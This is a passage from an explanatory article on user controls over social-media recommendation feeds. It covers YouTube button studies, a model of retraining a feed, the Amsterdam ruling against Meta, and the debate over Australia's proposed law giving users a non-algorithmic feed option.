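The social network Bluesky lets people replace the ranking altogether. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the feed builder's server and displays them in the order given. Angus and colleagues describe the result as a marketplace in which users design and share feeds. Feed builders can draw on Bluesky's existing users and posts, so they avoid the problem that makes X's published code of little use to a competitor.

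Only this third kind of control reliably lets a user set the objective, and only if she builds the feed or can edit its rules. Most people will pick a ready-made feed, so they choose among objectives that others have set. The builder may also have a conflict of interest. The builder of a popular feed could charge advertisers to let their ads through, as the maker of Adblock Plus did. Leaving a feed would still be easier than leaving a platform, because the user would keep her account and her friends.

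### Tests of the buttons

The best-known tests of feed controls concern YouTube. For the Mozilla Foundation study *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. They then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

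| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removing the video from the watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the best of these controls let through more than half of what people had tried to stop. But Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) found a much stronger effect on YouTube's home page in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts play many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" whenever the topic's videos appeared removed 88% of them from the home page on average, more than any other method they tested. It had little effect on the suggestions beside a video.

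Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The automated accounts had a single interest and pressed the same button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers were ordinary people who rejected videos when they felt like it. The two studies also measured unwanted videos differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that the button has some effect, but that a person has to use it much more than she might expect. Both tests predate YouTube's current system, but they still provide the kind of figure that was missing from YouTube's audit under the Digital Services Act.

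### The effort of retraining a feed

A user can also change what a feed shows her by ignoring what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how far ahead she has to think for this to be worthwhile. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive one. Her thoughtful side decides whether to start on an item, and her impulsive side determines how long she stays. The system tries to maximise her engagement using only data on her behaviour, so it tends to offer things she finds hard to stop watching, even when they are worth little to her.

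A simplified example shows the difficulty. Each evening an app can show a user either celebrity clips, which are worth 1 to her and keep her for an hour, or a documentary, which is worth 3 and keeps her for half an hour. The app favors the clips because they keep her longer. Suppose it switches to documentaries only after she has refused the clips on 20 evenings in a row. She gives up 20 in total by refusing, then gains an extra 2 every evening, so she needs ten more evenings to break even. Retraining the app is worthwhile only if she looks more than 30 evenings ahead.

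Someone who plans only a week ahead will watch the clips every evening, and the app will keep offering them. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can align the system with their own interests, while the rest end up serving the system's objective. This horizon can be long, so people who struggle with impulsive viewing may be the least able to retrain the feed.

A small, deliberate signal, even a single extra click, can considerably shorten the time a user needs to break even. If the app in the example responded to a button after two evenings, the user would break even on the third. This is a good argument for explicit controls, if the operator acts on them. The model can't show whether a real platform does, and an operator that profits from long visits has some reason to give the button little weight.

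### A choice that lasts

A control is also of little use if the app doesn't save the user's choice. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had a feed without profiling, as EU law requires, but returned users to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose the feed without profiling, and to keep that choice in place. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

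In Shirali's terms, the few taps at issue in the ruling are an effort that the user must repeat on every visit. By the time she remembers to switch, the first recommended video may already be playing. A lasting choice lets her decide once, thoughtfully, before there is anything to watch on impulse. Wells promised something similar for Australia, where platforms would have to offer the choice "and to respect that choice".

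People don't always use the controls they have. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it, or a little under half of the whole sample. On X, about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had already switched to the chronological feed. Neither figure predicts what Australians will do, because asking every user directly through a notification should reach people who would never have looked for a setting.

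### The case for leaving it to users

Albanese said in September, "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control." The argument has some force because, if users choose, no official has to decide whether a video about sadness helps or harms the person watching it, as the Commission's investigators had to in the TikTok case. People also want different things from a feed, and the same person may want football scores from accounts she follows on Saturday and something new on Sunday.

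Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher, gives a more practical reason in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026). Most adults get health information from social media, where much of it is misleading and comes from people with something to sell. Nickel thinks more control over recommendations could protect users from seeing such claims repeatedly. That control would not protect users who already follow the people making the claims.

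The rest of the Australian law is less neutral about content. The September draft lists material that services must keep from children, including material that promotes hostile attitudes towards women, and lets the minister add to the list. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and has promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. His criticism is stronger against the power to define harmful content than against the feed choice, which doesn't restrict any posts.

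*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the United States embassy warned in September against "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The government's announced plan would impose neither. But the draft lets the minister specify a tool "by reference to any matter", so a later minister might be able to require an opt-in system without a new law. The draft requires the minister to seek the eSafety Commissioner's advice before adding to the lists of harmful content and features, but not before specifying a tool.

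### What an off switch leaves in place

Angus and colleagues support more user control but think the government has concentrated on the wrong question. In their view, the important questions are which signals a ranking maximises, whose interests it serves and what effects it has on a large scale. A feed that rewards angry replies will still reward them for everyone who keeps the recommendations. They argue that choosing between two modes defined by the platform gives users only limited agency.

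The Greens wanted to address part of this by changing the default. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* explains that, under the system they favoured, platforms would need a user's explicit consent before showing her algorithmic content. This would probably move far more people off algorithmic feeds than an opt-out, since many never change a setting, but it might not suit all of them. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study liked Twitter's algorithmic selection slightly more overall than the chronological one, and a new user who follows nobody would open the app to an empty page. On TikTok, where the accounts a person follows matter less than on X, the following feed may be a poor substitute for the algorithmic one.

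An off switch can also remove features that help the user. Angus and colleagues describe how YouTube works with outside experts to adjust recommendations for minors. Some videos, such as make-up videos shown to girls, are harmless one at a time but may do harm in large numbers, so the system spreads them out. Australians under 16 no longer benefit from this because the country's social media age limit bars them from having accounts. A 17-year-old who switched to a feed of followed accounts would also lose this protection.

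If enough people left the recommended feed, the platform might improve it to win them back. It might also make the feed harder to stop watching for those who stayed. The more profitable response depends on why people leave, which a platform may not learn if it measures only time spent.

Individual choice works worst when the harm falls on somebody else. A user whose feed makes her slightly more hostile to her political opponents may enjoy the feed and have no reason to switch. Turning off recommendations may not undo their influence on her, since doing so on X had no detectable effect on attitudes after seven weeks. It also doesn't necessarily stop the platform from collecting data about her. GeekRadar notes that choosing the following feed does not by itself reveal what the app records.

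Some Australian researchers would go further than letting users turn off personalised recommendations. ADM+S, a research centre that studies automated decision-making, calls that option "a sensible start" but asks why a few companies should control both the network and the ranking. It points to Bluesky and Mastodon, a similar network, as live experiments in separating the two, though not as finished models for regulation. Australia may not need another law to try this. Under the September draft, a tool can be specified by the amount or kind of control it gives users, which seems broad enough for a rule that platforms must let people adjust the ranking's weights or use a feed from another provider.
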